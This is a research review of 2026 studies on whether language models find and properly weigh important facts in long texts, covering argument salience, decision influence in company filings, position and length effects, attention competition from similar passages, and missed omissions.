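A model's answer to a disputed question can favor one side through the order and space it gives each argument, even if every statement is true. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* examined this with eight models and 28 questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. A professional debater listed the main arguments on each side, 243 in all. The models answered each question five times at each of six lengths, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked which arguments appeared. Its labels agreed with those of two human checkers at least as well as the checkers agreed with each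 other.

No model covered more than 58% of the arguments on average, even with a limit of 1,000 words. Only 13 to 22% of arguments appeared in most of a model's answers at every length from 50 to 200 words. These percentages partly reflect variation between a model's attempts, so they don't measure exactly how many arguments it treats as essential.

All eight models tended to put arguments from the same political side first. On social questions, 62.5% of answers opened with a libertarian argument instead of an authoritarian one. On economic questions, 57.3% opened with an argument from the left. When models opened with an argument from the other side, they were also more likely to raise it only to reject it. On social questions, they rejected 9.6% of authoritarian opening arguments this way and 2.0% of libertarian ones. The economic results are less certain because they come from only nine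 questions.

The study shows that models from different companies can share a consistent set of priorities that many readers would dispute. Checking one model's selection against another's would not reveal this. The patterns don't show that the models misjudged which arguments were important, because the debater didn't rank the arguments and the study doesn't assess how sound they are. If the better arguments were mostly on one side, a model with good judgment would favor that side too.

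### What a good ranking can miss

A model whose rankings matched people's perfectly might still miss the clause that should stop the purchase. Suppose the buyer asks about the legal risks of buying the company. The hundred pages of letters about the harmless lawsuit are all about legal risk, so they get a 3. The sales contract gets a 2, because the clause that lets the customer leave is buried in other material. The best possible ranking by these grades puts the contract 101st, below all the letters. That ranking has an nDCG of 1, but a buyer who reads only the first 20 pages won't see the clause.

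Each passage is also graded separately. Soboroff lists this among the traditional simplifying assumptions of search research, along with the assumption that relevance depends on topic. Some TREC tasks have relaxed both assumptions. But under the usual method, each of the company's two hidden debts would get the same grade whether or not the other existed, even though the purchase is a mistake only if both exist.

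Soboroff also points out that assessors are predicting what they would put in a report they never write. Their grades don't record whether a passage changed anyone's mind.

Rankings made without a question have a different problem, because whether a fact changes the best action depends on the options as well as the text. The clause should stop the purchase at a price of 100, but at 80 it only reduces the gain from 40 to 10, so the buyer should still go ahead. If the price isn't in the files, a model asked only to summarize them can't tell these cases apart, and a ranking based on what its summaries include would be the same for both.

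A correlation over a whole list can also hide a serious mistake. If a model ranked the 21 questions about medical trials in the physicians' order, but moved their most important question to last place, its rank correlation with them would be 0.73, well above the physicians' agreement with one another. Yet a doctor who relied on the model's summaries could easily miss whether the treatment worked.

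## Does a fact the model can find change its decision?

A model can quote a fact correctly when asked and still make the same recommendation it would have made without it. To detect this, a tester has to measure both whether the model can find the fact and how much its judgment changes when the fact is present. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) measured both with company filings. As the text grew longer, one model still found the fact every time, but the fact's effect on its judgment almost disappeared.

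### One paragraph in an annual report

Liu and Liu started with the annual reports of twelve American companies. For each company, they wrote a paragraph about a specific risk, with amounts that a tester could check. The risk might be that the company was close to breaching a covenant (a condition of a loan) or owed money under a legal settlement. They discarded any paragraph that would have required changes elsewhere in the report to stay consistent.

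They also wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length for each company. The decision influence of the risk is the model's judgment when the risk paragraph is present, minus its average judgment when a neutral paragraph takes its place. For a text of length $\ell$, let $J_{\text{risk}}(\ell)$ be the judgment with the risk paragraph and $J_1(\ell)$ to $J_5(\ell)$ the judgments with the five neutral ones. The influence $I(\ell)$ is then

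$$I(\ell) = J_{\text{risk}}(\ell) - \frac{J_1(\ell) + J_2(\ell) + J_3(\ell) + J_4(\ell) + J_5(\ell)}{5}$$

Suppose a model gives a 40% probability of selling the shares when the text includes the risk, and 36%, 37%, 36%, 38% and 38% when each of five neutral paragraphs replaces it. The neutral average is 37%, so the risk has an influence of 3 percentage points. Liu and Liu averaged over five paragraphs because any one of them could shift the judgment slightly for reasons unrelated to the missing risk.

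To test the effect of length, Liu and Liu condensed each company's material into a short filing, then added unrelated accounting and legal text to bring the total to 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. Since the information about the company was always the same, the risk should have had the same influence at every length. Comparing a short excerpt with the whole report would have been simpler, but the whole report contains more information about the company, such as large cash reserves that make the risk less serious, so a sensible reader might respond to the risk less.

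For open models, the researchers calculated the sell probability from the probabilities the model assigned to the replies "buy", "hold" and "sell". Commercial services don't reveal those probabilities, so the researchers asked commercial models to estimate the chance that the company would default within twelve months. In a separate request, they asked each model directly about the covenant or settlement in the filing and compared its reply with an answer key.

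Even an irrelevant paragraph can shift a model's judgment a little. To measure this shift, Liu and Liu inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs into each company's filing, one at a time. They picked one result at random for each of the twelve companies, averaged those results, and repeated this 2,000 times. The spread of these averages is the noise floor. If the average influence of the real risks falls within that spread, it is indistinguishable in this experiment from the effect of an irrelevant paragraph.

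### Found every time but hardly used

The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and qwen3.8-max, a stronger commercial model.

| Length in tokens | 9B model: shift in sell probability | 9B model: risks found | Commercial model: shift in default probability | Commercial model: details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 12 of 12 | 6.06 points | 77% |
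| 8,000 | 0.5 | 12 of 12 | 3.79 | 76% |
| 32,000 | 0.1 | 12 of 12 | 4.59 | 72% |
| 128,000 | 0.4 | 12 of 12 | 3.15 | 74% |

*The shifts are for filings with the unrelated text placed first.*

At 2,000 tokens, the 9B model's shift was clearly above the noise floor. At 32,000 and 128,000, the shift was no larger than the effect of an irrelevant paragraph, whether the unrelated text came before or after the filing. The model never reported a risk in a filing that didn't contain one, so it wasn't passing the retrieval test by agreeing with whatever the question implied.

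The same thing happened when Liu and Liu asked the 9B model whether a credit-rating downgrade was likely. With the unrelated text placed last, the risk's influence fell from 4.9 points to 0.6. It also fell in two models from other families, from 1.6 points to -0.6 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.7 to -0.3 in gemma-4-12B. The retrieval results for these two models are less convincing, because they reported a risk in 5 to 25% of the neutral filings.

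The evidence is weaker for the commercial model. The risk's influence roughly halved in the table, but the decline was 2.5 points and not statistically significant when Liu and Liu averaged over both placements of the unrelated text. If length had no effect, a decline that large would occur by chance about one time in five. At 128,000 tokens, the risk's influence was above zero but not clearly above the noise floor.

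A larger open model, Qwen3.5-27B, responded much more strongly. The risk raised its sell probability by 10.5 points at 2,000 tokens and by about a third as much, 3.4 points, at 128,000. Liu and Liu conclude that greater capability delays the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Their results for open models fit that conclusion, but they tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the study doesn't show whether the strongest current models have the problem at these lengths.

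Liu and Liu also tested a version of the 9B model with further training, which is closer to what people use, and one result didn't fit the pattern. When the unrelated text came first, the risk made this version 3.0 to 5.1 points less likely to sell at 8,000 tokens and above. When the unrelated text came last, the risk made it slightly more likely to sell at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Liu and Liu have no explanation for the reversal, but it suggests that a model's response to a risk can depend on a document's layout as well as its length.

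### Telling bad risks from worse ones

A model that gave a risk too little weight might still recognize which of two risks was worse. Liu and Liu tested this by writing seven versions of each company's risk, from nearly harmless to close to default.

At 2,000 tokens, the 9B model's average sell probability was 23 percentage points higher for the worst version of a risk than for the mildest. At 128,000 tokens, the difference was only 4 points. Across pairs of versions of the same risk, the model still gave the worse one a higher sell probability 79% of the time, down from 93%, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model therefore kept much of its ability to rank the risks, but its sell probabilities hardly reflected how much they differed in severity. An investor could learn from the model that one loan problem was worse than another without learning that the worse one threatened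 the company's survival.

The commercial model did much better on this test. The gap between its default estimates for the mildest and worst versions shrank only from 35.8 points to 31.5. It still distinguished strongly between mild and severe risks at full length, which is another reason to be cautious about the apparent halving of its response.

The result can also depend on which judgment the model is asked to make. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap commercial model, the risk shifted the default estimate by 5.7 points at 2,000 tokens and by nearly as much, 5.3 points, at 32,000. Over the same range, the risk's effect on how often the model recommended selling fell from 16.5 points to 4.2. The model also found the risk for only seven of the twelve companies at 32,000 tokens, so part of its problem was retrieval.

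### Real disclosures in complete reports

Liu and Liu wrote the risks themselves, so they also ran a test with disclosures from twenty other companies' reports, published after the models' training data ended. They replaced each disclosure with neutral text and compared the model's judgment with and without it. They also removed from both versions any other passages that repeated the same amounts, because the model could have learned about the risk from those.

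In excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, the disclosures raised the 27B model's sell probability by 3.7 points on average, though the margin of error just included zero. The effect was 4.2 points for the sixteen disclosures that were clearly bad news. In the complete reports, the average effect was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of ±0.3 points. Yet the model answered the direct question about the disclosure correctly for all twenty companies.

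This test is more realistic but harder to interpret, because a complete report contains far more information about the company, and a good analyst might also give one settlement less weight after reading it. When the extra text was irrelevant, the same model still responded to the invented risks by 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens, so length alone may not explain why the effect fell to zero in the complete reports. The result depends on a single model, because the 9B model didn't respond to the real disclosures even in excerpts.

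### Where the fact gets lost

To find out why the risk stopped influencing the 9B model, Liu and Liu examined the model's internal activity. At the risk paragraph, the signs of risk-related content were about as strong in a 128,000-token text as in a short one, so the model was still processing the paragraph. At the end of the text, where the model produces its judgment, they found no signal specific to the risk at any length. They found none even at 2,000 tokens, where the risk clearly affected the judgment, so the model must have been drawing on information held elsewhere.

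This model carries information forward in two ways. Attention lets it look back at any earlier part of the text. The model also keeps a running summary, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates as it reads.

The two versions of a filing differed in only one paragraph, so Liu and Liu could swap the running summaries between them. They processed both versions to the end of that paragraph, combined the attention store from one with the running summary from the other, and had the model read the rest of the text. About 65% of the risk's influence disappeared when the risk was missing only from the running summary. When only the running summary contained the risk, about 44% of its influence appeared, even though the document didn't include the risk paragraph. Swapping the summaries of two neutral versions also changed the judgment, but in no consistent direction.

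Blocking all attention to the risk paragraph removed 44 to 48% of its influence, so both routes carry a substantial part of the information. The percentages don't have to add up to 100% because each route affects the other as the model processes the text.

Liu and Liu ran these swaps and blocks at 2,000 tokens, where the risk still influenced the judgment, so the results explain how the risk reaches the judgment but not directly why it fails to in a longer text. They suggest that the running summary has limited room and that other text crowds out the risk. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the summary's capacity to test it.

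Attention to the risk also weakens greatly in a long text. The five parts of the attention system that responded most specifically to the risk gave it 1.2 to 3.7% of their attention at 2,000 tokens and 0.02 to 0.06% at 128,000. But the longer text has 64 times as many tokens, and spreading attention over more text would by itself cause a drop of roughly this size. Liu and Liu also tried copying internal values from a short filing into the model as it judged a long one. This raised the decision score by nearly as much when the short filing contained no risk, so the test didn't isolate what the model had lost in the long text.

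### What restored the effect

Liu and Liu tested three changes to how the 9B model reached its judgment.

| Procedure | Shift at 2,000 tokens | Shift at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the filing and decide | 3.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Take notes on each section and decide from the notes | -0.1 | -0.1 |
| Read the risk paragraph again just before deciding | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Answer a direct question about the risk, then decide | 12.6 | 8.5 |

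*Shifts in sell probability, with the unrelated text placed first.*

The notes failed because they left out the risk. At 2,000 tokens, none of the 24 sets of notes contained it, and at 128,000 it was missing from 21. Each section's notes had a strict length limit, and the model filled them with routine figures such as revenue and expenses, often running out of space mid-sentence. Longer notes might have worked better. But the model also wasn't told what the notes were for, and as with other general summaries, it didn't prioritize the fact that mattered most for the decision.

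In the procedure that worked, the model first answered a direct question about the risk, including the amounts and current status. It then made its judgment with both that answer and the full filing available. With this procedure, the risk raised the sell probability for all twelve companies at 128,000 tokens. When Liu and Liu inserted the invented risks into the twelve companies' complete reports, the procedure also raised the average shift from -0.4 points to 4.3.

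Surprisingly, repeating the original paragraph did little, even though it puts the same fact in the same place. To see what made the difference, Liu and Liu compared several kinds of inserted text at 128,000 tokens, with the unrelated text placed last. The model's own answer shifted the sell probability by 5.5 points, and an answer written by the researchers shifted it by 5.6. The model's word-for-word copy of the passage shifted it by 1.8 points, and the repeated paragraph by 0.4. So the model didn't need to write the restatement itself, but a short, organized answer worked much better than a copy. The experiment can't show whether this was because of the answer's length, structure or wording.

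Longer reasoning reduced the risk's effect on the commercial model's estimated chance of default. At 128,000 tokens, the risk shifted the estimate by 3.1 points without extended reasoning, 2.2 with a little and 0.2 with the most. At 2,000 tokens, reasoning reduced the shift from 6.1 points to about 2. Liu and Liu treat this as a failure to use the risk, but the model could also have concluded, after more thought, that a single disclosure shouldn't raise the chance of default by six points.

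The successful remedy requires someone to know what to ask. Before making a recommendation, a model could answer a standard list of questions about loans, lawsuits and major customers. This could help with familiar risks, but it would help less with a danger that nobody had thought to list.

### How large should the shift be?

Liu and Liu have no independent standard for how much each risk should change an investment judgment, but their design partly avoids the need for one. The added text is irrelevant, so the correct shift, whatever it is, should be the same at every length, and shifts of 3.2 points in a short text and 0.4 in a long one can't both be right.

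The lack of a standard matters more when judging the remedies. A direct question raised the shift at 128,000 tokens to 8.5 points, well above the 3.2 points the model showed in a short text without help. The model may have corrected its earlier neglect of the risk, or it may have overreacted because the question made the risk prominent. The comparison filings contained no risk to restate, so the result doesn't show whether restating a trivial risk would also have a large effect. A test based on a choice with known payoffs, like the company purchase, could distinguish correction from overreaction because the correct response would follow from the numbers.

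A fact can also shift the model's probabilities without being relevant to the decision. For example, raising the sell probability from 37% to 40% would rarely change what an investor does. But even a tiny shift could change the decision if the probabilities were almost even. Decision influence is therefore best at detecting whether a fact affects the model's judgment at all.

Percentage-point shifts also tend to be smaller when the starting probability is close to zero. Liu and Liu found that the unrelated text made the models modestly more optimistic. If it had lowered the sell probability from 30% to 5%, evidence that previously added 3.2 points would have added only about 0.8, even if the model gave it the same weight. The actual change in optimism was probably too small to explain most of the decline, but reporting the change in odds as well would have made this easier to check.

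The sizes of the effects are very uncertain because there were so few companies. With 95% confidence, the 9B model's average shift at 2,000 tokens was between 1.4 and 5.1 points, and the commercial model's was between 1.6 and 11.7. The decline in the 9B model is much better established than the exact size of either model's response.

Some decisions have a clear right answer, so there is no doubt about how strongly a model should respond. *MWE-ECL* (2026) pairs a retrieval check with a decision whose correct answer can go against what the nearby words normally suggest. Context from much earlier in the text should override the nearby words, but it didn't always, even when the model could retrieve it on request. This supports Liu and Liu's distinction between finding information and using it.

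### Is the main problem finding facts or using them?

Other studies from 2026 trace most mistakes to retrieval. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, tested six agents on 830 difficult questions. The agents searched about 100,000 documents, and human annotators had marked those that contained enough information to answer a question. For five of the six agents, 52 to 64% of errors came when the agent had retrieved none of the marked documents. On questions where only some agents retrieved a marked document, those agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

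In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about long conversations. They combined three ways of storing the conversations with three ways of searching them, and GPT-5-mini answered from the five entries each search returned. Retrieval failed on 11 to 46% of questions, depending on the combination. They classified only 4 to 8% of questions as cases where the model received at least one relevant entry but answered wrongly because it failed to use what it had received.

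Searches can also find part of the evidence and miss the rest. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, a search that returned ten excerpts found at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

These findings don't contradict Liu and Liu's, because the studies use "retrieval" to mean different things. In the search studies, retrieval determines which text reaches the model. In Liu and Liu's experiment, retrieval meant being able to report the risk when asked. The risk was always in the model's context, so the search failures that dominate the other studies couldn't occur.

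The studies also measure different kinds of use. A question about an old conversation specifies what the user wants to know, so a model that has the right entry can often just report what it contains. What Yuan and colleagues call using a fact is therefore closer to what Liu and Liu call retrieving it. The 9B model retrieved the fact perfectly but failed to let it change a judgment about something else. Yuan and colleagues' evidence that models reliably use relevant information applies to answering questions about that information, and doesn't show that models will weigh it properly in a decision.

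Which problem causes more errors also depends on how good the search is. For conversations stored in their original wording, failures to use retrieved information made up about 13% of Yuan and colleagues' errors with a simple keyword search, but 33% with their best search. The share rose because the better search removed many retrieval failures, while failures to use retrieved information stayed at 5 to 6% of questions. In the study by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 was the exception among the six agents: 52% of its errors came after it found a suitable document, or 76% excluding runs that ended without an answer. Some of these errors were only differences in formatting, so the figures overstate how often Kimi K2.6 misunderstood the evidence.

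A fairer comparison gives the same model the same questions with different amounts of help. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, did this with no text, the full text, excerpts found by a search, and only the necessary passages. The gain from having those passages alone serves as a reference. If $S$ is the model's score, the share of that gain it achieves in condition $c$ is

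$$\frac{S_c - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{needed}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

The scores of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, show how much the answer depends on the task.

| Task | No text | Full text | Search excerpts | Necessary passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial texts of up to 16,000 tokens | 0.008 | 0.526 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Questions that link separate passages | 0.301 | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.795 |

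*F1 scores for the model's answers.*

On the artificial texts, the model achieved about 52% of the possible gain with the full text and nearly all of it with excerpts. The search worked almost perfectly, so the model's difficulty was in using a long text. On the linked questions, it achieved 79% with the full text but only 52% with excerpts, probably because the search missed some of the passages it needed. Stronger searches narrowed this gap, but the model still did better with the full text. A tester who used only one of these tasks could misjudge where the model needed to improve.

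Model size matters as well. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that small models still performed poorly when the search was perfect. Using the retrieved text was a bigger obstacle for them than finding it, even on ordinary questions.

The best evidence on newer and stronger models comes from *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026). People wrote 15,000 questions about charts, tables and complex pages in real documents, and marked the pages needed to answer them. The researchers then tested nine models on 1,452 of the questions under four conditions.

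| Model | No document | Correct pages | Three pages found by search | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0% | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |

*Partly correct answers count as half.*

Finding the right pages was clearly not Claude Opus 5.5's only problem, since it fell 18 points short of a perfect score even when given them. When it had to find the pages itself, it scored another 3 to 7 points lower. That average drop understates the difficulty of searching a long document, because the chart questions came from single-page files with nothing to search.

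Many of the remaining errors came from misreading tables. Given the correct pages, the nine models averaged only 28.9% on questions about tables from financial reports. GPT-5.4 scored 27.7% on those questions when it was given images of the pages, but 68.5% when the researchers added a text copy of the tables. Misreading a table is a different failure from not finding a fact or giving a known fact too little weight.

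The same experiment suggests that reading a document in parts isn't always harmful. When given all the pages, the models processed documents of more than eight pages in batches and combined their findings. Claude Opus 5.5 still came within 3 points of its score with the correct pages. In Liu and Liu's experiment, by contrast, notes on each section removed the risk's influence. The two experiments used very different models and length limits, but the task probably mattered too, because Sourati and colleagues asked a specific question about each document, while the notes in the investment experiment were general.

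## Why do models miss or underweight facts that matter?

A model may miss a fact, or give it too little weight, because of where the fact is, how long the text is or what else the text contains. Long texts usually differ from short ones in several of these ways at once, so it takes careful experiments to separate the causes. A model may also miss a fact because the fact shares no words with the question, because a general summary leaves it out or, as Liu and Liu suggest, because other text displaces it from the model's internal running summary. If an important fact is missing from the text, the model may not notice.

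### Position

The best-known explanation, from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), is the fact's position in the text. In its tests, models received a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. They did best when that document came first or last. GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 points when the document was in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

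Li and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. They used 20 documents and 500 questions in each language, and put the right document in five different positions. The table shows the gap between the best and worst positions in percentage points.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
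| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

*All models answered without extended reasoning.*

The best of five scores will be slightly higher than the worst even if position makes no difference, so gaps of 2 points could be mostly chance. Most models still did slightly worse in the middle, which suggests a small real effect. With extended reasoning, the two DeepSeek models tested were more consistent across positions.

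The other 19 documents were chosen at random, so few of them would have resembled the right one, which probably made the test easier. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a school math problem at the end or in the middle of three kinds of filler: other problems with worked solutions, other problems without answers, and unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news.

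MiMo-v2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi, solved 96% of problems placed at the end of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, but 8% of those placed in the middle. When the surrounding text was unrelated prose, it did 2 points better in the middle than at the end. So the middle position hurt this model only when the surrounding text resembled the task. Across the five older models in the study, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end. Of these five, only Qwen2.5-7B did clearly worse in the middle of unrelated prose, by about 30 points.

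Newer models have improved, but not with every kind of filler. When the filler was worked solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 did about equally well in both positions at 64,000 tokens, while Xiaomi's newer model still lost 32 points in the middle. When the filler was unanswered problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this may be interference from other questions rather than an effect of position. A model can easily answer the wrong problem when the text is full of unanswered ones.

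Models tend to give extra attention to the first and last tokens, whatever those tokens mean, according to research summarized in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026). This may help explain why they miss facts in the middle of a long text. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the design of these models favors both ends even before training. The last tokens have a direct route to the output, and the first tokens have many indirect ones, because every later token can draw on them. In a small model, the dip in the middle got relatively deeper over the first 100 steps of training.

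The paper's conclusion that the effect is structurally inevitable seems too strong, because 100 steps is a tiny part of training and GPT-5.2 hardly shows the effect. The pattern also depends on the task. On *MGAL*'s missing-sentence task, most models did best in the middle. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work in which position made only a marginal difference in practical search systems. Position alone is therefore unlikely to explain why a strong current model missed a clause, unless similar clauses surround it.

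### Length alone

A long input could hurt a model's performance even if the model finds the right passage and nothing distracts it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this by separating the two parts of short tasks, such as a math problem and its final question, with up to 30,000 tokens of essays. In a separate request, they asked the model to recite the whole task. With 30,000 tokens inserted, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, but its accuracy at answering them still fell by 24.2%.

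To test whether the essays had distracted the model, the researchers replaced them with blank spaces, and then hid the filler from the model's attention altogether. In the last version, the model could use only the original problem, but it processed the two parts as if they were 30,000 tokens apart. Llama's accuracy on the multiple-choice problems still fell by 21 points, from 63%. The distance between the parts didn't fully explain the losses, because accuracy still fell by up to 20% when the researchers put all the blank space before the problem, keeping its two parts together.

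Two of the three commercial models that Du and colleagues tested were much less affected. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the multiple-choice problems and 7 on math, while Gemini 2.0 lost 4 on the multiple-choice problems and gained 6 on math. The third, a Claude model, lost 68 points on the multiple-choice problems, but its results are hard to trust because the figures for two unrelated tasks are identical. The researchers didn't test whether the commercial models could recite the problems exactly, so the finding about perfect retrieval applies only to the two small open models.

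Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, questions whether hiding the filler isolates the effect of length. Liu reproduced the loss on multiple-choice problems with two other models, whose scores fell 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. But on a simple retrieval task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. If length were the cause, the visible filler should have lowered the score at least as much. Liu attributes the drop to the gap that hidden filler leaves in the token numbering, which models never encounter in training.

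Blank space isn't harmless either. Liu also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B multiple-choice problems with about 4,000 tokens of different fillers.

| Filler | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, hidden | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

Both of Du and colleagues' stricter tests therefore replaced the distraction with something else that can hurt performance. This weakens their case that length itself harms reasoning, but doesn't refute it. Liu didn't test visible neutral text on these problems beyond about 4,000 tokens, so length could still do harm in longer texts.

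The best evidence on newer models comes from the problems that Zhang and colleagues placed at the end of the text. The four newer models solved 94 to 100% of these, with no consistent decline between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens. A large, general penalty for length would probably have shown up, but the result doesn't rule out a penalty in texts of a million tokens or on tasks harder than school math, which is easy for these models. Scores on tests like GraphWalks and Oolong do fall as the text grows, but the longer texts also contain more links to follow or entries to count.

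Du and colleagues also found a remedy that helps whichever explanation is right. The model first recites the relevant part of the text, then answers from a fresh prompt containing only that part and the question. On math problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised the score of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. The remedy still depends on the model identifying the relevant part of the text.

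### Competition from similar text

Before producing each token, a model scores the earlier parts of the text by how well they match what it needs at that point, then divides its attention according to the scores. If the relevant passage has a score of $s^*$ and the other passages have scores $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$, the relevant passage's share is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

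Real models score individual tokens, and do so in many parts of the network at once, but this example scores whole passages to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a text contains the relevant passage and 100 others. The relevant passage scores 9, a near match scores 8 and an unrelated passage scores 1.

| Near matches among the 100 | Relevant passage's share of attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 71% |
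| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 3% |

Because the shares of attention must add up to 100%, every near match takes attention away from the relevant passage. The exponentials turn small differences in score into large differences in attention. With these scores, about 1,100 unrelated passages draw as much attention as one near match. A company's routine invoices would take little attention from the clause that lets a customer leave, but two hundred almost identical clauses could take nearly all of it.

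Liu tested this idea on five small open models. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. The rest of the text was either neutral, such as random words, or made up of similar statements, each about one of 51 things. With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. With similar statements, it was right only 11 to 21% of the time at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

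The paper also measured the share of attention that the right statement received, using the eight parts of each model that focused on it most in a short text. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how much the filler hurt the model, while the logarithm of the text's length explained only 2 to 8%. The filler barely hurt Qwen2.5-1.5B until the share fell to about 35%, after which the harm grew quickly.

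These results are less clear than the title suggests, because many of the texts contradicted themselves. The list had only 51 things on it, so some of the similar statements gave a different code for the river. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, models were right 97 to 100% of the time when there was no contradiction and 25 to 52% of the time when there was. Even a perfect reader can only guess if a text gives two codes for the river and no reason to prefer either. Similar statements about other things, which are better examples of near matches, lowered accuracy only a little in these shorter texts. Their effect in longer texts is unknown, because every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction.

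The attention measurements don't establish a cause either. Liu didn't test whether changing the model's attention changes its accuracy, so low attention could be a result of whatever makes the model answer incorrectly.

Two other studies used questions with only one right answer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the length of the text fixed and varied how many passages were near matches, meaning they were on the question's topic but didn't contain the answer. On one set of questions at 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of near matches caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in performance, compared with the 10% expected if each did equal harm. The pattern was similar for most of the models and questions. The table of attention shares also shows this pattern. The first 10 near matches reduced the relevant passage's share by 76 points, and the next 90 reduced it by only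 19. Removing half the near matches would therefore help very little.

Gao and colleagues also found that filtering out passages helped mainly by shortening the text, which suggests that length itself makes models perform worse.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave two small models a passage that contained the answer and the 19 strongest competing passages that didn't. They then replaced 15 of those 19 with weaker competitors of the same length. Microsoft's Phi-2, one of the two models, gave exactly the right answer 52.5% of the time with the right passage alone, 24.5% with the strong competitors and 30.5% after the replacement.

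The replacement recovered only 6 of the 28 points lost, but four strong competitors remained. They could account for much of the other 22 points if the first few competitors cause most of the harm. The number of passages and the length of the text could also contribute. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gain from the replacement nearly disappeared when the passages were 80 words long instead of 50.

Most of these models are small or old. The strongest evidence that competition still affects leading models comes from Jain and Velingker, whose test asks a model to find five words in alphabetical order. Scattered near misses made Claude Opus 4.6 fail almost every time, though they did much less harm among words from real documents. Of the explanations so far, competition has the best support for 2026 models, but how much it matters in ordinary files is uncertain.

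### Noticing what is missing

Suppose a company's files include a signed contract with every major customer except the largest. The missing contract might be the most important fact about the files, but no passage mentions it.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler version of this problem. They gave models two copies of a document, one with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, lists of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The two copies came to only about 5,000 tokens on average, and a short program could have found every missing line.

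The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes. In a separate test, three models had to find added lines instead of missing ones, and all three scored around 99.5% on poems. Part of that gap is because the added lines were from Harry Potter and would have stood out in a poem.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models overlook missing lines because, unlike an added line, a missing line gives them nothing to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 83%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where. The study covers models from 2025 and earlier, so current models may score much higher.

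*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) found a similar weakness in a more practical task, checking medical notes. Some doctors use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54 to 86% of the errors. Developers often check notes with a second model, called a judge, which compares each note with a transcript of the consultation. The study tested whether judges notice omissions.

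The researchers started with notes that contained every important fact from the transcript, then made flawed copies with one fact removed, added or altered. A judge was right if it scored the flawed copy lower than the original, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Eight versions of a judge from OpenAI's GPT family were right 79 to 94% of the time on additions and alterations, but only 50 to 63% on omissions. Two of these versions had the same weakness when run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they were right 95 to 96% of the time on additions and alterations and 55 to 68% on omissions.

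Rewording the instructions, asking the judge eight times and having software optimize the prompt didn't produce a usable detector. Allowing more reasoning helped some judges, but it also helped them with additions and alterations, so the gap remained.

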